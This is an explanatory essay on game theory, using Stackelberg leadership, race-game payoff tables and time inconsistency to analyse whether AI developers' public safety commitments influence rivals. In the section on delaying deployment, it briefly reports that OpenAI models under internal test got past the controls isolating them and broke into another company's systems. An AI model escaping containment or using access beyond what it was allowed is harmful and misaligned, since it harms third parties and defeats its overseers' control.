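# Stackelberg leadership as a model for safety commitments between rival AI developers

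## What are a Stackelberg leader and a pre-deployment safety commitment?

A Stackelberg game is an economic model in which one player commits to a course of action and another sees that commitment before making its own choice. The German economist Heinrich von Stackelberg described it in 1934 for firms that compete over how much to produce. A company that builds advanced AI seems to do something similar when it announces that it will hold back a model until the model has passed certain safety tests, and hopes that its competitors will take notice. The comparison is attractive because economists know a good deal about when moving first is an advantage. It is also easy to overstate, because a published policy may be easier to reverse than the building of a factory.

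### Players, payoffs and leaders

In game theory, a game consists of players, the choices open to each, and a number for each player at every combination of choices. A player is anyone who decides independently. Two companies that each pick a release date are two players, while a company and its testing department usually count as one. The number is called a payoff, and it represents everything the player cares about in that outcome. For example, a company's payoff might be 3 if both companies delay and 5 if it releases alone.

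*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026), a reference work on game theory and machine learning, uses the prisoner's dilemma as a first example. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 3. If both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. A player's best response is the choice that gives the highest payoff against a given choice by the other player. In this game, defecting is the best response whether the other player cooperates (5 beats 3) or defects (1 beats 0). A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices in which each player's choice is a best response to the other's, so neither gains by switching alone. The only Nash equilibrium in the prisoner's dilemma is mutual defection, although both players would be better off if they both cooperated.

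The stag hunt is a less bleak game. Two hunters get 4 each if they hunt the stag together. A hunter who goes after a hare gets 3 whatever the other does, and one who goes after the stag alone gets 1. Both hunting the stag is an equilibrium, and so is both hunting hares, so each hunter's best choice depends on what they expect the other to do.

So far, the players have chosen without seeing each other's choice. In a Stackelberg game, the leader commits first, and the follower observes the commitment and then gives its best response. In another of Garrido-Merchán's games, the leader can play A or B and the follower X or Y. The follower does best by matching X with A and Y with B. The leader gets 2 from A and X, 4 from A and Y, 1 from B and X, and 3 from B and Y. If both choose at once, the leader plays A, because A gives it more whichever move the follower makes. The follower therefore plays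 X, and the leader gets 2. If the leader can commit to B in advance and show that it has done so, the follower plays Y and the leader gets 3.

But once the follower has settled on Y, the leader could raise its payoff further, to 4, by going back to A. A follower that expects this will ignore the announcement and play X. The leader therefore needs commitment power, the ability to bind itself to a strategy even if another choice would later give it a higher payoff.

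In Stackelberg's original setting of competing firms, the follower produces less when the leader produces more. Suppose two firms have no costs and the market price equals 12 minus their total output. If they choose output simultaneously, each produces 4 units and earns 16. If one firm commits to 6 units first, the other produces 3, and the leader earns 18 while the follower earns 9. A developer that leads on safety hopes its rival will instead move in the same direction. Stackelberg leadership can produce either response, depending on the follower's payoffs.

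### What developers promise before deployment

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains models at or near the limit of current capability, such as OpenAI or Anthropic. Deployment means putting a model to use, usually by releasing it to the public. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) sets out separate precautions for internal deployment, when the company's own staff use the model. A safety commitment is a developer's public promise, made before deployment, to test, safeguard, delay or withhold a model under stated conditions.

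Most such promises pair a level of dangerous capability with the precautions it calls for. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, describes the original version of this design, in which Anthropic also promised to pause if it could not put the precautions in place in time. OpenAI has a comparable scheme, described in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). The company tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to improve itself, and sets two thresholds for each. A model at the High threshold could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and OpenAI promises adequate safeguards before deploying one. A model at the Critical threshold could open new routes to severe harm, and OpenAI promises adequate safeguards during development as well.

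The promised testing includes automated evaluations, which OpenAI can repeat as often as it updates a model, and slower examinations led by experts. The safeguards vary with the danger. For models that could help someone with basic scientific training make chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) lists automated filters on what users ask and receive, access controls, paid searches for weaknesses, and security against theft of the model.

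If the safeguards are not ready, the developer delays the model. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. It also cited an incident in which OpenAI's models, during internal tests, got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into systems belonging to the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI stopped one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks while it strengthened its research environment, and put its largest planned training run of that kind on hold. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concluded that Astra did meet the threshold, the first OpenAI model to do so, and that it needed stronger safeguards. A developer that keeps its word withholds a model for as long as the safeguards are not good enough, even if that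 means never releasing it.

The wording of these promises changes. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was revising the framework while applying it, so the 2025 text is a better guide to the form of a safety commitment than to OpenAI's current rules. Constantin also put the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%, which gives some idea of how much extra computing safety measures can require.

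The computing power that monitoring uses is one reason for a developer to care what its rivals do, since a competitor that skips the monitoring can use that power for something else. Even a developer with no interest in market share would have to care, because the danger to the public depends on every frontier model in use, and one company's restraint does not reduce the danger from other companies' models. Anthropic calls this a collective action problem and argues that if one developer paused while others continued with weak protections, the least careful would set the pace. OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but only after confirming that the risks had changed and publicly acknowledging the adjustment. More recently, in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI has called for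 collective action among developers, together with government measures, to keep safety in step with capability.

### Binding, observable, verifiable

People who discuss such promises tend to ask whether they are credible, but that word is too broad. Garrido-Merchán defines a credible commitment as a promise the follower believes, and *Autodeleveraging* (2025), a finance paper that treats an exchange as a leader and its traders as followers, requires the leader's policy to be "observable and credible to followers". Neither phrase explains why a follower would believe the promise. A follower could have several reasons to believe it, and a promise may provide only one of them.

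A commitment is binding if its maker cannot abandon it, or would lose more than it gained by doing so. The law can impose such a loss. In its Frontier Governance Framework, published in May, OpenAI (2026) explained how its practices line up with legal requirements in California and the European Union, and noted that some of its internal practices go further. A developer that drops a legally required practice risks a penalty, which may or may not exceed the gain. There is no such penalty for dropping a voluntary practice. The strength of a commitment also depends on who decides whether the conditions for release have been met. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal safety group makes recommendations, the company's leadership can approve or reject them, and a board committee oversees the result. The people responsible for the company's commercial success therefore also make the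 final decision on whether its safety conditions allow a release.

A commitment or an action is observable if the follower sees it before choosing its own action. Rivals can read a published policy on the day it appears, but they will find it much harder to see what the developer then does internally.

A commitment is verifiable if credible evidence can show a rival whether the developer has kept it. Promises within a single policy differ widely in how easy they are to verify. Anthropic promises to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, and anyone can check whether it does. OpenAI's promise to "sufficiently minimize" a risk before deployment is harder to check, because a rival would need the test results, some reason to trust them, and a shared idea of what is sufficient. The promises that are easiest to check are often about paperwork, but rivals care most about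 promises about the state of a model they cannot examine.

In practice, a commitment can be binding, visible or verifiable without being all three. A confidential contract with a ruinous penalty for early release would bind a developer but would not influence its rivals, because they would not know about it. A press release is visible to everyone but may not bind anyone. In the game with A and B, the leader needs B to be binding, and the follower needs to see B before it moves. The follower does not need to verify B, because the rules of the game guarantee that the leader will do what the follower sees, whereas no such rule governs a company's announcement.

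### The race game

A small game with fixed numbers makes these distinctions easier to test. Fernández Domingos and Han designed it for the experiment with human participants reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026). Two companies race to develop a technology. In each round, each company chooses Safe work, which moves it forward one step, or Unsafe work, which moves it forward one and a half. From the fifth round on, each round has a 20% chance of being the last, so a race lasts nine rounds on average. The company with more steps at the end wins 100 points, and a tie splits the prize.

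In each round, the companies also share 4 points in proportion to their speed, and a Safe company gives up 1 point for its caution. Two Safe companies earn 1 point each per round, and two Unsafe companies earn 2 each. If one company is Safe and the other Unsafe, the Unsafe one earns 2.4 and the Safe one 0.6.

These advantages come with a private risk, p. A company that has been Unsafe throughout, and then wins or ties, suffers a setback with probability p and loses everything it has earned, including the prize. For example, a rushed product might fail badly enough to ruin its maker. A company that loses the race does not face this risk. The game also leaves out harm to anyone else, which Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge as a limitation. This is a serious limitation for AI, because much of the concern is about harm to outsiders.

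This version keeps only two strategies, Safe in every round and Unsafe in every round, so each developer makes one choice for the whole race. If both choose Safe, each gets half the prize plus 1 point in each of nine rounds, for a total of 50 + 9 = 59. If only one chooses Unsafe, it gets 100 + 9 × 2.4 = 121.6 if it avoids the setback, which it does with probability 1 − p, so its expected payoff is 121.6(1 − p). Its Safe rival gets 9 × 0.6 = 5.4. If both choose Unsafe, each has an expected payoff of (50 + 9 × 2)(1 − p) = 68(1 − p).

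| Outcome | Payoff to | General form | p = 0.3 | p = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both Safe | each developer | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| One Unsafe, one Safe | the Unsafe developer | 121.6(1 − p) | 85.12 | 48.64 |
| One Unsafe, one Safe | the Safe developer | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| Both Unsafe | each developer | 68(1 − p) | 47.6 | 27.2 |

At p = 0.3 the race is a prisoner's dilemma. A developer does better by choosing Unsafe whether its rival chooses Safe (85.12 versus 59) or Unsafe (47.6 versus 5.4). Both therefore choose Unsafe and get 47.6 each, although they would get 59 each if both chose Safe. At p = 0.6 the race is a stag hunt. Each developer does best by matching its rival, so both choosing Safe and both choosing Unsafe are equilibria. Fernández Domingos and Han calculate that the race changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt at a p of about 0.515, and that above about 0.921 the only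 equilibrium is for both to choose Safe.

Limiting the game to two strategies makes the Safe player look somewhat better off. In the fuller game, a rival can be Unsafe in the first round, copy its opponent afterwards, and beat an always-Safe developer by half a step at almost no risk.

Both developers face the same p in the table. A variant with unequal risks will also be useful, where the leader's p is 0.4, perhaps because it has better engineers, and the follower's is 0.6. These numbers are invented for illustration. Each cell gives the leader's payoff first.

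| | Follower Safe | Follower Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Leader Safe | 59, 59 | 5.4, 48.64 |
| Leader Unsafe | 72.96, 5.4 | 40.8, 27.2 |

The leader does better by being Unsafe whatever the follower does, and the follower does better by matching the leader. This is the earlier game with A and B, where Unsafe replaces A and Safe replaces B. In that game, the leader gained by committing to B, which it would otherwise have avoided, and the follower could rely on that commitment. A developer can offer only a policy, which its board can amend and its rivals can at best partly check. Which of the leader's advantages remain when the commitment is a company policy?

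## What does the leader gain by committing, and when can a follower rely on it?

A leader gains from committing only if the commitment changes what the follower does. It does in the market Stackelberg studied, and the arithmetic of that market shows where the leader's advantage comes from and why a leader that can still revise its promise can lose that advantage.

### How a leader profits in Stackelberg's market

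In the earlier example, two firms have no costs and face a price of 12 minus their total output. If the leader makes L units and the follower makes F, the follower's profit is F × (12 − L − F). That profit is highest when F = (12 − L)/2, so the follower makes one unit fewer for every two that the leader adds. The leader can work this out in advance and compare the profit it would earn from each level of output after the follower responds.

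| Leader's output | Follower's best response | Price | Leader's profit | Follower's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 16 | 16 |
| 5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 17.5 | 12.25 |
| 6 | 3 | 3 | 18 | 9 |
| 7 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 17.5 | 6.25 |

Firms that choose at the same time end up in the first row. A leader does best with 6 units, which earns it 2 points more than in the first row and leaves the follower with 7 fewer. This gain depends on the follower cutting back from 4 units to 3. If the follower stayed at 4, the price would fall to 2 and the leader would earn only 12.

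But once the follower has fixed its output at 3 units, the leader's best response is to cut its own from 6 to 4.5, which would raise its profit from 18 to 20.25. A follower that expects this has no reason to stop at 3, and if the leader stays free to adjust, both firms go back to making 4 units each. MobLab's *Stackelberg Competition*, a teaching note for a classroom version with two airlines, uses the same reasoning to show that the leader loses its advantage if it can change its schedule after the follower has chosen.

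### The best commitment a leader can make

The definition of the leader's problem is the same for any game with two players. Write x for the leader's strategy, y for the follower's, u(x, y) for the leader's payoff, and BR(x) for the set of the follower's best responses to x. The leader looks for the x that achieves

max over x of [ max over y in BR(x) of u(x, y) ].

The inner maximum matters only when the follower has several equally good responses. It means assuming that an indifferent follower picks the response that is best for the leader. Garrido-Merchán calls the solution a strong Stackelberg equilibrium. In the weak version, an indifferent follower picks the response that is worst for the leader.

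The leader can commit to a mixed strategy, which picks among actions with fixed probabilities. The earlier game with A and B shows why a leader might want to do this. It comes from a 2006 paper by Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm on how to compute a leader's best commitment. The follower gets 1 if it matches X with A or Y with B, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the leader commits to playing A with probability a. The follower expects a from X and 1 − a from Y, so it plays Y as long as a is below one half. The leader then expects 4a + 3(1 − a) = 3 + a, which increases with a. At a = 1/2 it gets 3.5, compared with 3 for committing to B outright and 2 for not committing at all. If a goes just above one half, the follower switches to X and the leader's payoff drops to about 1.5.

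Committing to B already gives the leader 1 of the 1.5 points of gain, so Garrido-Merchán is mistaken in concluding from this game that a leader restricted to a single fixed action gains nothing.

The leader's best commitment leaves the follower exactly indifferent, so the result depends on how the follower is assumed to break ties. In this game the leader can avoid relying on that assumption by playing A 49% of the time, which makes Y strictly better for the follower and lowers the leader's payoff by only a hundredth of a point.

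Conitzer and Sandholm's method extends the calculation to larger games. For each response the follower could choose, it finds the leader's most profitable mix of actions among those that make that response a best one for the follower. It then selects the most profitable of these mixes. Conitzer (2016) explains in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* that a computer can do this quickly even for large games, whereas nobody knows an equally fast general method for finding a Nash equilibrium.

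Von Stengel and Zamir (2010), in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, proved that a leader who can commit to any mixed strategy does at least as well as in the Nash equilibria of the simultaneous game. The result also covers correlated equilibria, in which a mediator privately advises each player and both do best to follow the advice. Conitzer explains that if the leader commits to its part of any Nash equilibrium, the follower's part is still a best response. The leader can therefore get at least its equilibrium payoff if the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour, and it may find a better commitment. If the follower may break ties against the leader, and the leader cannot prevent this by slightly adjusting its commitment, the leader's payoff could fall anywhere in a range, but that range still compares favourably with the range of Nash payoffs.

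The theorem applies only to the leader's best commitment, and other commitments can leave the leader worse off. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who commits to rock will lose. In the race game with p = 0.3 for both developers, a leader that commits to Safe gets 5.4, because the follower does better by choosing Unsafe whatever the leader does. The leader's best commitment is to Unsafe, which earns it the same 47.6 it would have earned without committing. Von Stengel and Zamir also found that most of their conclusions no longer hold with three or more players, which matters because the AI industry has more than two frontier developers.

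### How much caution the leader would choose

In the variant of the race game with unequal risks, the leader has a 0.4 chance of a setback and the follower 0.6. The following results are calculated from the game's invented payoffs, and nobody has tested them in an experiment.

Without commitment, both developers choose Unsafe. If the leader can commit to Safe, the follower's best response is also Safe, and the leader gains 18.2 points and the follower 31.8. In Stackelberg's market, by contrast, the leader profits at the follower's expense.

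The leader can do better still by committing to be Safe with probability q. The follower then expects 59q + 5.4(1 − q) from Safe and 48.64q + 27.2(1 − q) from Unsafe. Safe is at least as good when 32.16q ≥ 21.8, or when q is at least about 0.678. As long as the follower is Safe, the leader expects 59q + 72.96(1 − q), which rises as q falls. The leader therefore wants to be Safe about 68% of the time, the lowest rate that keeps the follower Safe.

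| Leader's commitment | Follower's best response | Leader's payoff | Follower's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Unsafe | 40.8 | 27.2 |
| Safe with probability 1 | Safe | 59 | 59 |
| Safe with probability 0.68 | Safe | 63.5 | 41.8 |

The leader gains 4.5 points by moving from full caution to partial caution, and the follower loses about 17. The public may lose as well, but the race game leaves out harm to outsiders. A developer that cared about such harm would have different payoffs and might always choose Safe.

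Aiming for the exact minimum is risky. If the leader were Safe only 67% of the time, the follower would switch to Unsafe and the leader's payoff would fall from 63.5 to about 17. A leader unsure of its rival's payoffs would want a margin, which would lower its own payoff only slightly, to about 62.5 if it were Safe 75% of the time.

A mixed commitment also requires that the follower know the odds but not see the result before it chooses. Conitzer points out that committing to a mixed strategy is different from randomly picking an action and then committing to it. If the follower could see which action was picked, it would match the leader each time, and the leader would average about 53, less than it gets by always playing Safe.

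No developer is likely to announce a lottery over its safety measures. The closest practical counterpart is probably partial caution, such as full safeguards for some models and lighter ones for others. The race game has no payoffs for partial caution, so the 68% does not predict how many safeguards a company would adopt. More generally, though, it illustrates that a developer that commits only to influence its rival has an incentive to look for the least caution that has the desired effect.

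### Why the leader would like to change its mind

Suppose the leader has promised to be Safe and the follower, trusting the promise, has chosen Safe. The leader then gets 59 if it keeps its promise and 72.96 if it breaks it. Breaking it reduces the follower's payoff from 59 to 5.4. The Stackelberg model rules this out by requiring what Conitzer calls an absolute commitment. Without one, the follower will ignore the promise, as in the game with A and B, and both developers will be Unsafe.

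Economists call this problem time inconsistency. A plan is time-inconsistent if it is the best plan when it is made but its maker will later prefer to abandon it. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, analysed the problem for governments. One of their examples is a flood plain where it would be best if nobody built. The government could announce that it will never pay for dams and levees there, but once people have built houses, protecting them becomes the better policy. People who understand this build on the plain anyway, and the government then builds the levees.

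Kydland and Prescott call a policy consistent if it is the best choice in each period, given what people have already done and given that policymakers will choose in the same way later. Choosing policy this way leaves out its effect on earlier decisions. People act today on what they expect the government to do later, but when the government chooses, it treats those actions as fixed. Similarly, a developer's promise can influence a rival only until the rival has chosen. After that, the developer has one less reason to keep it.

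Patents raise the same difficulty. A government promises patents to encourage invention, but once an invention exists, the efficient policy would be to let everyone use it. Few people think governments should cancel patents at that point. Most people consider instead which rule would work best over time, and Kydland and Prescott argued that policymakers should choose economic policies in general this way.

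A leader can face this problem even if it made its commitment in good faith. *Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2004) stresses that the problem arises even if the government and its citizens want the same thing and nothing unforeseen happens. A developer could sincerely publish a safety policy, learn nothing new about the risks, and still do better by speeding up once its rival had slowed down.

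In reality, developers learn new things, which weakens the case for rigid rules. A company that could never revise its policy might have to keep using a test that researchers had shown to be useless. But it can be hard for a rival to tell a revision prompted by better evidence from one prompted by a chance to get ahead.

### Factories and policy documents

If the follower distrusts the leader because the leader is free to change its mind, the leader might profit from giving up that freedom. This is the central idea of *An Essay on Bargaining*, by the economist Thomas Schelling (1956). In his example, a buyer wants to persuade a seller that he will pay no more than $16,000 for a house, though both know it is worth $20,000 to him. The buyer can make an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would then cost him over $21,000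 in total, so he would walk away. A seller who sees the bet does best to accept $16,000.

A penalty could do the same for the leader in the race game. If the penalty for breaking the promise were more than 13.96 points, the leader's best response to a Safe follower would be to stay Safe. The follower could then predict the leader's behaviour from the payoffs, without having to trust its character.

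Schelling also explained how such a device can fail. The seller might find the third party and offer a small sum to release the buyer from the bet. He argued that many contracts only move the negotiation to somebody else, and that they work to the extent that this person is hard to reach or has no reason to give way. In another example, a board of directors authorises an agent to pay at most $16,000 and cannot meet again for several months. The agent can hold firm because nobody is available to change the instruction. A developer's board can usually meet when it likes, and its rivals know this.

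A factory is a more dependable commitment. *Robert Aumann's and Thomas Schelling's Contributions to Game Theory* (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2005) describes how Michael Spence and Avinash Dixit applied Schelling's idea to industrial investment in the late 1970s. A firm can commit itself to high output by building an expensive plant with low running costs. This can be profitable even if it raises the firm's average costs, because competitors respond by producing less.

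In the market with two firms, suppose that the price is now 15 minus total output and that each unit costs 3 to make, which leaves every profit in the earlier table unchanged. Before the follower chooses, the leader pays 19 for a plant that it cannot resell and that makes units at no further cost. The leader's best response to 3 units is now 6, and the follower's best response to 6 is still 3. The leader sells 6 units at a price of 6, takes in 36, and keeps 17 after paying for the plant. That is more than the 16 it would earn without a commitment, even though making 6 units at 3 each would have cost only 18. The follower can rely on the commitment without trusting the leader's word, because it can see the plant and work out that the leader will want to use it.

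Publishing a policy does not change the leader's payoffs in this way. A leader that announces it will be Safe still gets 59 for keeping the promise and 72.96 for breaking it, unless something outside the document lowers the payoff for breaking it. The Academy observes that easily reversed commitments do not win large concessions, and OpenAI was able to revise its framework while applying it.

Some safety spending is made up front, like the cost of building a plant, so a developer that has already built a monitoring system saves less by abandoning it than one that has yet to pay for it. In the race game, though, even paying for all the caution in advance would not keep the leader Safe. Caution costs 1 point a round, or 9 points over an average race. A leader that had already spent those 9 points would expect 68 points from staying Safe and 72.96 from switching, so it would still switch. Most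 of the temptation comes from the prize for winning, which prepaid safety work does not remove.

Reputation can sometimes supply the missing penalty. Schelling considered it a powerful means of commitment, and occasionally the only one, but he added that others must know both what the party promised and what it did. A developer that publishes its policy meets the first condition. But if rivals cannot find out whether it followed the policy, it may be able to break its promise without losing its reputation.

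Safety policies also tend to promise a range of acceptable conduct rather than one exact action. *The Limits of Limited Commitment* (Bizzotto, Hinnosaar and Vigier, 2022) studies leaders that can commit only to a set of actions and remain free to choose within it. If the available sets are intervals that do not overlap, the leader's payoff lies between what it would get by choosing simultaneously and what it would get with full commitment. In the two-firm market without the plant, those payoffs are 16 and 18. A leader that can promise only to make "at least 5 units" will make exactly 5 and earn 17.5. A promise of at least 6 would earn it the full 18, because the leader would later want only to produce less, which the promise rules out. A minimum safety standard could work just as well if it excludes the conduct that would tempt the developer. A standard loose enough to permit Unsafe work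 would not constrain the developer's choice in the race game.

Bizzotto and colleagues also found that, with other collections of sets, partial commitment may leave a leader with less than its lowest payoff in the simultaneous game.

### When the follower has reason to respond

A rational follower will change its behaviour in response to a commitment only under certain conditions:

- It sees the commitment in time.
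- It is still free to choose.
- It expects the leader to carry the commitment out.
- It knows the payoffs on which its best response depends.

The variant of the race game shows what goes wrong when one of these conditions fails.

If the follower does not see the commitment, it will expect the leader to be Unsafe, as the leader would prefer to be without a commitment, and will be Unsafe itself. A leader that has bound itself to Safe then gets 5.4, which is 35.4 points less than the 40.8 it would have had without committing. Schelling called a commitment that the other side cannot see "a needless surrender of flexibility". The follower may also see the commitment imperfectly, and even a small amount of noise can matter.

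Even a visible commitment can fail if the follower learns of it too late. Schelling imagined two people bargaining by letter, where each offer binds its writer on signing but the other person learns of it only on delivery. Both may sign before either letter arrives and be stuck with incompatible positions. Similarly, a developer may have signed contracts, hired staff and started training before it hears of its rival's promise. In the race game, the follower gains 10.36 points by answering a Safe leader with Safe rather than Unsafe (59 instead of 48.64). If it would lose more than that by abandoning its existing plans, it will stay Unsafe even if it believes the promise.

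The follower does not need to be certain that the leader will keep its promise. If the follower chooses Safe, it gains those 10.36 points if the leader keeps the promise, but loses 21.8 if the leader breaks it, getting 5.4 instead of 27.2. Since it has about twice as much to lose as to gain, it should choose Safe only if it thinks the leader is at least 68% likely to keep the promise. The same figure appears in the leader's best mixed commitment, because the follower's payoff is the same whether the leader planned to be Unsafe or broke a promise to be Safe. The Academy makes a similar point about military deterrence, where a threat can work if the other side thinks it is likely enough to be carried out.

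Whether 68% is a reasonable level of trust depends on what the follower knows about the leader. If the follower knows that the leader gets 59 for keeping its promise and 72.96 for breaking it, and that nothing penalises a breach, it should put the chance of the promise being kept at zero. It could reasonably be more trusting if it had evidence of a penalty, or if it believed that the leader valued avoiding harm to the public at more than 13.96 points. A sincere leader may care enough about the public to keep its promise, but that will not influence a rival that does not know about it.

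The follower must also know its own payoffs, and the important number is its risk of a setback. At a risk of 0.8, Unsafe work is so unattractive that the follower should choose Safe if it sees even a 19% chance that the leader will keep its word. At 0.5, choosing Unsafe against a Safe leader gives the follower 60.8, while choosing Safe gives it 59. A follower that estimates its risk at 0.5 will therefore choose Unsafe even if it trusts the leader completely, and the leader that keeps its promise will get 5.4.

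## Would a rival answer caution with caution?

A leader's promise to be careful can influence a rival only if the rival's best response to caution is caution. In the race game, whether the follower responds this way depends on its risk of a setback. When the two developers are alike, an unconditional commitment (a promise to act in one way whatever the rival does) therefore has surprisingly little effect.

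### When both developers face the same risk

The follower's best response changes at the two earlier risk thresholds. If the leader plays Safe, Safe is at least as good as Unsafe for the follower when 59 ≥ 121.6(1 − p), which requires a risk p of at least about 0.515. If the leader plays Unsafe, the condition is 5.4 ≥ 68(1 − p), which requires p to be at least about 0.921.

| Risk of a setback | Best response to a Safe leader | Best response to an Unsafe leader | Effect of promising to be Safe |
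|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.515 | Unsafe | Unsafe | The leader loses the race |
| 0.515 to 0.921 | Safe | Unsafe | Both developers reach the better equilibrium |
| Above 0.921 | Safe | Safe | None |

When p is below 0.515, the promise fails however firmly it binds the leader. At p = 0.5, a leader that keeps its word gets 5.4, but it would get 34 if both developers were Unsafe. A more visible or more credible promise would not help, because the follower already believes it and takes advantage of it. When p is below about 0.132, the developers do not even share an interest in caution, because each gets more when both are Unsafe than the 59 it would get if both were Safe. Only people outside the game then have a reason to want them to slow down.

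Between 0.515 and 0.921, the leader's promise settles which of two equilibria the developers reach. Once the follower has chosen Safe, the leader has no wish to go back on its promise. At p = 0.6, for example, switching to Unsafe would lower its own payoff from 59 to 48.64. It needs to be believed, but it does not need a penalty to keep it honest. (Being believed may still be hard, because a leader that secretly planned to be Unsafe would also like its rival to expect caution.)

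The promise matters most in the lower part of this range. A developer that thought its rival equally likely to be Safe or Unsafe would choose Safe without any promise if p were above about 0.66. Between 0.515 and 0.66 it would choose Unsafe without a promise, but the leader's promise could lead it to choose Safe.

Above 0.921, each developer is Safe whatever the other does, and nobody needs to lead.

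In the symmetric game, both developers have the same payoffs, so an unconditional promise to be Safe is either useless or doesn't need to be binding. If both would rather answer caution with caution, the leader will keep its promise willingly. If the leader would be tempted to break its promise, the follower has the same temptation to exploit it.

Commitment power changes the outcome only when the developers' risks differ. The follower's risk must be between 0.515 and 0.921, so that its choice depends on the leader's. The leader's risk must be below 0.515, because otherwise the leader would keep its promise anyway, and above 0.132, because otherwise the leader would prefer a race to mutual caution. The earlier variant, with a risk of 0.4 for the leader and 0.6 for the follower, meets these conditions.

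The result fails if the two roles are swapped. If the developer with the 0.6 risk leads with Safe, its rival chooses Unsafe, because it gets 72.96 that way instead of 59. The leader then gets 5.4 instead of the 27.2 it would get without the promise. So the promise has to come from the developer with the lower risk from its own carelessness. This is awkward for a company that leads on safety because it rates the dangers higher than its rivals do. Such a company might achieve more by sharing its evidence, since a rival that raised its estimate of its own risk from 0.4 to 0.6 would become willing to match a Safe leader.

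These results also depend on each developer choosing once for the whole race. If developers can change their choice between rounds, Fernández Domingos and Han calculate that being Safe in every round is not an equilibrium at any of the three risk levels they studied. At p = 0.6, a follower that stayed Safe throughout would earn 59 points on average. If it were Unsafe in the first round only, it would win by half a step and earn about 102, while the leader would get 8.6. Even at p = 0.9 the follower would get about 97, because one Unsafe round in nine or so carries only a small part of the full risk. An unconditional promise to stay Safe therefore encourages the rival to be Unsafe briefly, which a leader could discourage by making its promise depend on what the rival does.

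### Substitutes and complements

Economists have long asked whether a rival follows a leader's example or does the opposite. In *Multimarket Oligopoly*, Bulow, Geanakoplos and Klemperer (1983) drew the distinction that economists now use. A firm plays more aggressively by producing more or charging less. Two firms' choices are strategic complements if more aggressive play by one raises the other's gain from being slightly more aggressive, and strategic substitutes if it lowers that gain.

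Output in Stackelberg's market is a strategic substitute. The follower gains 12 − L − 2F per unit from a small increase in its output F, and this gain falls as the leader's output L rises. This is why the leader commits to producing more than it otherwise would. If speed in AI development worked like output, the leader's best commitment would be to go faster.

Prices often work the other way. Suppose two firms have no costs, and each sells 6 units plus the difference between its rival's price and its own. If they set prices at the same time, both charge 6 and earn 36. If one firm can commit to a price first, its best choice is 9. The follower then charges 7.5 and earns 56.25, while the leader earns 40.5. A developer that leads on safety hopes for a similar result, in which it holds back, its rival holds back somewhat less, and both do better.

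In this example, the follower gains more than the leader, as it did in the unequal race game, so each firm would rather wait for the other to lead. The leader would also like to cut its price to 6.75 once the follower has settled on 7.5. A binding commitment therefore matters here even though the firms are identical, because they can choose any price, whereas the symmetric race game has no intermediate options.

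Bulow and colleagues found that competition in either price or quantity can produce strategic substitutes or complements, depending on demand. They also showed that with complements, a firm gains by investing less in fixed costs than it otherwise would, whereas an oversized plant is profitable when competitors respond by cutting back.

In the race game, safety choices are complements whenever a setback is possible. Unsafe work is 53.6p points more attractive to the follower when the leader is Unsafe than when the leader is Safe. This is because a setback destroys everything the follower has earned, and a follower racing against a Safe leader expects to win outright and so has more to lose.

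But complements are not enough to make the follower switch to Safe. At p = 0.3, the follower gains 42.2 points by choosing Unsafe instead of Safe against an Unsafe leader, and 26.1 against a Safe one. The leader's caution reduces the gain by about 16 points, but Unsafe is still the follower's better choice.

A small change to the payoffs turns the choices into substitutes. Keep p at 0.3, and suppose that if both developers are Unsafe, they cause an accident that lowers each one's payoff by a further 45 points. Each developer's payoff when both are Unsafe is now 2.6, so the follower answers an Unsafe leader with Safe, which gives it 5.4. It still answers a Safe leader with Unsafe. The leader's best commitment is now to Unsafe work, which gives it 85.12 because the follower responds with Safe. In this version of the game, the fear of a shared disaster benefits the developer that commits to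 Unsafe work first, although people often cite that fear as a reason for developers to restrain themselves.

### Choosing when to release

The race game treats safety as a choice between two ways of working, but a developer often promises instead not to release a model until it is ready. *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026) studies two firms that begin development at the same time and choose only when to release.

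Quality in Qi's model rises with development time, quickly at first and then more slowly, and harm to society falls as quality rises. The first firm to release takes a fixed share of the market, and the second takes the rest. If they release at the same moment, they split it equally. Each firm's payoff is its quality multiplied by its market share, reduced for the time it has waited:

payoff = e^(−rt) × (1 − e^(−γt)) × market share.

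Here, t is the release time, r is the rate at which firms discount later profits, and γ is how fast quality improves. In Qi's main example, r is 0.1, γ is 1, and the first firm gets 70% of the market. The units of time are arbitrary.

A monopolist would wait to release until the proportional gain from further improvement had fallen to the discount rate, which happens at time ln(11), or about 2.40. With a competitor, each firm must choose between releasing first, which earns 70% of the value of a worse product, and releasing second at 2.40, which earns 30% of the value of a better one. At first, the product is so poor that following is better. The two options are equally good at about 0.38, which Qi calls the pre-emption time. After that, each firm would rather release just before its rival, so neither can safely wait. On a scale where a perfect product scores 1, quality is about 0.32 at 0.38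 and 0.91 at 2.40. A planner who also counted harm to the public would release at 2.64.

Qi does not consider what happens if only one firm binds itself to wait, but the answer follows from the formula. Suppose firm A cannot release before 2.64. Firm B no longer has to fear that A will release first, so it waits until 2.40, the date a monopolist would choose, and takes 70% of the market.

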